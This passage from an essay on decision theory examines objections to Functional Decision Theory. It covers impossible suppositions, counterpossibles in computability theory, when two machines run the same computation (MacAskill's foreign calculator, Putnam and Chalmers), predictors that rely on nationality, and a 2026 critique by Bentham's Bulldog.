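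Demski concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He originally argued that none could. He said that physics is mathematics, so a causal theorist who supposes that a physical event had gone differently is ultimately supposing that a mathematical fact had been different. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system by its state and the rules for how that state changes. One can put in a different state and apply the same rules, and the result is well defined even if the sudden change breaks a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

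His withdrawal leaves FDT worse off than CDT on this point. He had also said, correctly, that CDT takes its causal graph as given too, but FDT has no counterpart to Pearl's methods for finding such graphs. His point about EDT holds up better. An evidential theorist who can prove in advance what she will do has to say what it would mean to learn that she had acted differently, which would contradict what she has proved.

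Demski also mentions a toy theory, modal UDT, in which "possible" is defined using the logic of provability. Under this definition, a deterministic agent can have several well-defined possibilities to compare, even though it takes only one action. He offers this as a sign that a solution exists, but does not claim that it covers realistic cases.

### A supposition that could have been true

Some of the trouble disappears if the agent supposes something else. Schwarz first rules out the most familiar candidate, the ordinary English conditional about the act. Suppose the opaque box is in fact empty. The natural thing to say is that if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. In places Yudkowsky and Soares write as though you would find a million dollars in it. Schwarz accepts that this is right on a "backtracking" reading, because if you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen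 it and filled the box. People hear that reading more readily when the predictor is very reliable. But he thinks that facts about who gets rich cannot settle what an English sentence means, and he advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and speak only of FDT's output.

He then asks why they need an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents are possible, even if they do not follow FDT.

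Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as though it behaved like the other one, which again requires the impossible supposition.

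Whether this rejection succeeds depends on how the prediction is made. The experimenters copied Andy at 7 a.m., so if he had been a different kind of agent by then, they would have copied a different kind of agent. Nothing about that supposition is impossible. The same holds for any predictor who studies the agent herself. It does not hold for a twin built independently on the far side of the universe, like the aliens' calculator. That twin would still run the original function if the agent here had been different, so an agent who makes Schwarz's supposition has no reason to cooperate with it. FDT's impossible supposition leads the agent to cooperate in that case, but it also leads to results like the one in Procreation, where the man must imagine his father's choice changing along with his own.

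In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek explains the difference through two readings of the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". On one reading, it refers to a particular mathematical function, which could not have had a different output. On the other, it refers to whichever function the agent uses in the imagined situation. Similarly, the factory might have installed a different program in a calculator, but multiplication could not have given a different product. The second reading also explains how Schwarz can say that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box imagines her decision function having that output without imagining anything impossible.

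Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that this second reading is enough to get FDT's main results, since an agent who adopts it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. It also suits people better, since few of us know which function describes how we decide. The two readings coincide only for an agent who is certain that she would be using the same function even if its output were different. Kocurek suggests that this might be true of someone who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, a theorist wholly convinced of one decision theory, or an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Fiona, who knows that she follows FDT, appears to be such an agent. So the second reading avoids the difficulty for most people, but not for the agents Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

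### Counterpossibles that mathematicians use

If FDT must keep its impossible suppositions, it matters whether reasoning from an impossible supposition is ever legitimate. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard account of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the conditional is trivially true, whatever B is. Jenny (2018) argues in *Counterpossibles in Science* that computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve, provides a counterexample to this account.

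Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of predicate logic is valid. Nor can any algorithm decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt, or whether an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic is true. A machine with access to all the answers about validity could work out the answers about halting, but not those about arithmetic. Textbooks express this with conditionals. It is true that if validity were decidable, halting would be decidable too, but false that arithmetical truth would be. On the standard account of counterfactuals, both conditionals are trivially true, so every undecidable problem would reduce to every other.

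Computability theory gives a good answer to the worry that mathematical suppositions always behave as they do in a reductio. In Euclid's proof, the conditional stays true whatever one adds to its "if" clause, but some conditionals in computability theory do not. For example, if validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable. This conditional becomes false if one adds to its "if" clause that arithmetical truth is decidable as well.

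Jenny also ranks impossible situations by how near they are to ours. Mathematicians already sort undecidable problems into levels of difficulty, and Jenny builds the "worlds" from those levels. The more problems a world treats as decidable, the further it is from ours. FDT cannot use this ordering, because a decision function applied to one fixed input is a finite calculation, and all such calculations belong to the lowest level, along with 6288 + 1048. The ordering therefore cannot be used to work out what would happen if one of them had a different output. In Jenny's model, a conditional whose "if" clause contains an outright contradiction is still trivially true, and Jenny recommends extending the approach one science at a time. FDT would need its own ordering and a justification for it.

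Kocurek offers a more general method, which treats someone who makes an impossible supposition as temporarily reinterpreting the words in it. To judge the conditional, she looks for a reinterpretation and a possible world that together make the "if" clause true, and checks whether the "then" clause is true as well. This also answers Schwarz's worry about coherence. The agent may suppose "A and not A" with a reinterpreted "not", while the theorist describing her keeps the ordinary "not" and can assign her probabilities that obey all the usual laws.

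The method makes FDT's suppositions coherent but does not specify what depends on what. Let "+" stand for an operation that matches addition except that it takes 6288 and 1048 to 7337. Working calculators would still show 7336 in a world like ours, but would show 7337 in a world where people built them to carry out the new operation. FDT needs to pair the new meaning of "+" with the second kind of world, and Kocurek accepts that context must determine which reinterpretations are reasonable.

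He suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings or graphs bring the most utility across typical situations. Agents trained on many rounds of Newcomb's problem would probably learn to imagine the prediction changing with their choice, because those that did would end up richer. But choosing conditionals for their payoffs presupposes the standard of success that causal theorists reject, so nobody could use these conditionals to defend FDT against CDT.

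## When two machines count as running the same computation

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of computing the same function. An FDT agent therefore has to know which physical systems compute her decision function before she can tell which parts of the world to change along with her output. Even a complete theory of impossible suppositions would not tell her this. Identifying these systems looks easy in Yudkowsky's 2010 example because the inspector takes the meaning of the calculators' keys and displays for granted when she concludes that both would multiply 678 by 987. MacAskill uses another pair of calculators to argue that nothing in the machines themselves determines what they compute.

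### The foreign calculator

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an ordinary calculator and another from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows –7336. Given 1048 – 6288, the ordinary one shows –5240 and the foreign one shows 5240.

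Suppose the foreigners use the minus sign as we do. Their machine then works out the sum and reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. But perhaps in their country a minus sign marks a positive number, and a number without one is negative. Then "–7336" is how they write 7336, and the two machines differ only in notation. An engineer could not tell from complete wiring diagrams which description is correct, because the wiring is the same under both descriptions.

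MacAskill's argument runs as follows:

1. Which algorithm a machine runs depends on how one reads its inputs and outputs.
2. The physical facts do not favour one reading over another.
3. FDT's advice depends on whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm.
4. FDT's advice therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reading, so there is no fact about what the agent should do.

He applies this argument even to a predictor who simulates the agent. She should take one box if the simulation's symbols are read so that it ran her algorithm, but both boxes if they are read so that it ran a different one. He expects the same problem for any account that requires the two algorithms only to be similar.

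He also worries that unintended systems may count as running the agent's decision function. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if one can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states. Many mappings are possible, so a system may run many algorithms at once, and some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's decision function. If so, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and the economic effects could outweigh whatever is in the boxes.

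### Relabelling the outputs

One commenter on the essay answered that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure once one relabels their outputs. Anyone who reads 7336 on the ordinary display knows that the foreign one shows –7336, whatever the foreigners mean by it. Similarly, if a simulation gives its answers in French, the agent compares "one box" and "une boîte" with "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", and prefers the first pair. She can ignore differences in weight, speed and power consumption between herself and the simulation because the contents of the box do not depend on them.

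This answers the example well. FDT requires only a dependable way to get from one machine's output to the other's, whether or not the machines run the same algorithm in any deeper sense. Both readings of the foreign minus sign provide the same way to do this.

A pragmatic version of FDT that appeared in July 2026 makes this idea its starting point, and declines to define when two algorithms are the same. It counts two functions f and g as isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ such that

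g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)).

In other words, relabelling the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. For the calculators, φ leaves the input 6288 + 1048 unchanged and reverses the sign of the displayed answer, so both orders give –7336. The relabelling can ignore some things, such as a key that only one calculator has or what happens when someone jumps on a calculator.

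An agent who follows this version begins with the act that CDT recommends and its expected payoff. She then looks for likely matches between her decision process and other processes in the world. For each match, she works out her best choice assuming the other process responds accordingly, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She departs from CDT only if this raises her expected payoff.

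Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem would otherwise take both boxes, find the opaque one empty, and get $1,000. If q is the probability that the predictor's program matches hers, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, so she switches to one box if q is above 0.1%.

She estimates q the way programmers judge whether two programs do the same job. Two sorting programs can work quite differently and still return the same list. If she can't read a program's code, she can run it on many inputs and look for one where its output differs from that of her own program.

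### Too many mappings

Two machines need more in common than outputs that match after relabelling to count as running the same computation, because such a match is too easy to get. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem once produces one of two outputs, and so did a coin that landed heads yesterday. We can match the coin to the agent whatever she chooses, by labelling heads "one box" if she takes one box and "two boxes" if she takes both, yet nobody thinks that her choice has any bearing on the coin.

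The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a loose enough definition, every ordinary object runs every finite program that takes no input. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the corresponding steps from other starting states and inputs. Both calculators meet this condition because each would have responded systematically to a different sum. The coin does not, since it would have landed the same way if the agent had faced a different problem.

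Chalmers's condition rules out most accidental matches and makes a match with the US economy very unlikely. It still allows one system to run several algorithms, as Chalmers accepts. MacAskill's second premise therefore still holds for the foreign calculator, although the ambiguity is harmless in that case.

The July 2026 version adds that a match must be exploitable, meaning that the agent can understand it and gain by acting on it. It answers the economy example by saying that nobody has proposed a plausible match of this kind between a brain and the economy. But exploitability does little to separate real matches from false ones. An agent would gain a great deal if her choices matched the winning lottery numbers, so only the requirement that the match is probably real can rule that case out.

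To see how that requirement could work, suppose a predictor reads a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The July 2026 version recommends taking both boxes, because nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. One could check by having the same person play many times and vary her choice. A good simulator's predictions would vary with her choices, while her gene would stay the same. This difference is real but hard to establish for a predictor who meets each player only once.

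Abram Demski accepts that FDT needs facts about which computations a system runs, but thinks other theories need them too. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations taking place in it, whatever it is made of, so someone who denies that there are such facts would have to give up computational theories of the mind. Even if he is right, FDT still needs an account of these facts, and the only other people his argument commits to needing one are those who hold computational theories of the mind. Demski also concedes that the multiplicity of computations is one of the main obstacles, and that a successful account must not imply that very many physical processes run very many algorithms at once.

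Some people who favour FDT make the same criticism as MacAskill. In the online discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a participant who calls the theory a major advance lists its flaws, beginning with the assumption that each physical system corresponds to a unique function. Another participant describes a version that a computer could run, in which a person converts a decision problem into formulas of provability logic and the program finds the answer. The participant admits that the conversion is most of the work. Whoever does it must decide which formula represents the predictor, which raises MacAskill's question.

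### Scots and English

MacAskill has another objection, which applies even if it is always clear which algorithm a system runs. He says that most ways of predicting a choice do not involve running the chooser's algorithm. For example, the predictor might know only where the player comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and English people both. Or she may know how the player has acted before, or have painted the transparent box in the player's favourite colour. She does not have to be very accurate either. With the usual prizes, an evidential theorist takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

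FDT would apparently treat these as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. He adds that the original intuition in favour of taking one box did not seem to depend on the predictor's method.

Several commenters replied that taking both boxes is right when the prediction rests on nationality. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for no English player. A Scot gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. An English player gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. One commenter noted that EDT might also recommend both boxes here, because an English player who takes one box always finds it empty. If a player knows her nationality and the predictor's rule, that knowledge screens off her choice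 from the contents of the box, as the slip of paper screened off the two sums from each other in Yudkowsky's dice example.

The commenters have the stronger argument about this case, but it weakens one argument for FDT. Suppose there are equally many Scots and English players, and that 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box. On average, one-boxers leave with $900,000 and two-boxers with $101,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a similar gap when they argue for one-boxing in the standard problem. They can say that this predictor rewards being Scottish rather than taking one box, but then the fact that one-boxers end up richer is not enough to show that one should take one box. It also follows that one can't apply FDT to a Newcomb problem that specifies only the predictor's accuracy, because FDT's recommendation depends on her method.

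Demski has some sympathy with MacAskill here, and thinks there is a clear intuition that FDT takes both boxes too often. He also suggests that the link with nationality might be more than a correlation. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why a Scottish player takes both boxes. If her decision function had a different output, the other readers might choose differently too.

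Whether this matters depends on how many Scots already take one box. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots only if most of them take one box. If 30% currently do, the readers would raise the figure to 40% and the box would stay empty. If 45% do, the readers would raise it to 55% and the box would be full. The player's best choice would then depend on how many strangers reason enough like her, and FDT has no agreed way to count them.

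### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp distinction where no sharp difference exists. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking problem, that inclines people to take one box and causes money to be in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Then he adds an agent who examines the process and fills the box if the process will make the player take only that box. He assumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, and asks why it should matter that the process works through another agent.

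A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that it would not matter, because the process still comes before the player's decision and so FDT still recommends both boxes. This seems right, since FDT's recommendation depends on whether something computes the player's function, and an agent who merely checks for a lesion does not compute it.

MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He gradually makes the process itself more complicated until it is as sophisticated as a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking only one.

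Commenters answered that any theory that tells people to choose the best option will have such switches. If someone is choosing between two hotels as the price of one rises a penny at a time, at some point she should change hotels. But the hotels are then almost equally good, so the switch hardly affects how well off she is. FDT's switch is equally harmless if the probability of a match rises gradually, because the two options in the earlier calculation are worth the same when that probability is 0.1%. If matching is all or nothing, however, the advantage of taking one box could jump from –$1,000 to $999,000 in a single step.

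Demski points out that small physical changes can also greatly change CDT's advice when they alter what causes what. Cutting a thin wire, for instance, may stop a button from working. The comparison is fair, although anyone can test the wire by pressing the button. But two neighbouring processes in MacAskill's series might predict equally well, and then no record of their successes would show whether only one of them runs the agent's computation.

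The July 2026 version accepts that the advice will switch and even switch back. The agent usually takes both boxes against a perceptive person with limited insight, but she takes one against a full simulator. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both in reality.

### Correlations that new source code cannot break

A 2020 proposal for distinguishing subjunctive dependence from mere correlation is to consider what would happen if the agent could choose her own source code. On this test, a correlation counts as subjunctive dependence if no choice of code would break it, and as mere correlation otherwise.

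This agrees with FDT in several cases. If the predictor relies on nationality, an English player could choose code that takes one box and the predictor would still treat her as English, so her choice and the prediction are merely correlated. The same is true if the predictor relies on a gene. If the predictor instead simulates whatever code the agent has chosen, the prediction will still match her choice, so that correlation survives.

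The definition fails, however, for the calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares used to separate subjunctive dependence from a common cause. If someone installs a different program in the calculator built by humans, the aliens' calculator will keep adding, and the displays will no longer match. An agent could break the correlation with an independently built twin in the same way. A defender could say that the agent's choice of code also determines what code the twin runs, but that assumes the relation the proposal was supposed to define.

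Another suggestion, from an online commenter, is that two outputs are subjunctively dependent if they vary together across the possible worlds that share the relevant inputs. This definition doesn't mention causes. Calculators on opposite sides of the universe easily meet it, but a lesion and the choice to smoke might too.

### The June 2026 critique

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog develops this last difficulty in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Suppose an FDT agent asks only what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm had a certain output. Learning that it outputs "smoke" would make her expect to have the lesion, so she would refrain from smoking. The standard evidential theorist also refrains, but an FDT agent is not supposed to.

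One possible repair is to count only effects on other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now evidence about the output of another algorithm, so the repaired theory again implies that she should not smoke.

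The essay also raises the problem of algorithms that are similar but not identical. If an agent's function had a different output, would her brother's also differ? If one version of an AI model had a different output, would the next version's? Bentham's Bulldog says that there is no fact about this, and that FDT therefore gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. A measure of similarity could not simply use the correlation between decisions, because FDT distinguishes correlation from subjunctive dependence. It also should not depend on irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes.

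Two further arguments in the essay are less successful. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who has been psychologically identical to her until then, and the twin defects. The agent should apparently defect too. But then the two have behaved identically and seem to run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, which would make their algorithms different again. A defender of FDT can answer that different functions can give the same output, as addition and multiplication both give 4 for 2 and 2. If the agent's function cooperates with true copies of itself, a twin who defects was not running it, even if she defects too.

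The other argument compares two predictors that make mistakes in exactly the same cases, one that reads a gene and one that runs a simulation. Bentham's Bulldog says FDT recommends taking both boxes against the first and one box against the second, and thinks this is absurd. A reader replied that FDT recommends taking both boxes each time, because a simulation that always agrees with the gene does not respond to the player's decision.

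Another reader tried to show that FDT can handle differences between programs without relying on statistics. In the reader's example, twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. The first twin's program is written in C, and the second's is written in a language identical to C except that capital and small letters swap roles. The first twin supposes that her program cooperates through some sequence of steps. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence gives another valid sequence, so her program would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language does not change what it does, so her twin cooperates too. The same reasoning shows that if she defects, her twin also defects, so she cooperates.

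This works because the agent can prove that the differences don't matter, as she could with the foreign calculator's minus sign. It does not help with a brother, or with a predictor who has only a rough model of her. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is a reply that defends FDT's answers, but it leaves the problem of defining FDT's suppositions to others.

One commenter said that such cases are hard because the world is complicated, not because the theory is flawed. For example, someone deciding whether to vote might need to estimate how far her decision influences similar voters, and vote if the figure is at least 0.02. She can apply this rule once she has the figure, but from surveys she can learn only how often similar people vote when she does. Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT does not specify what else the figure is supposed to measure.
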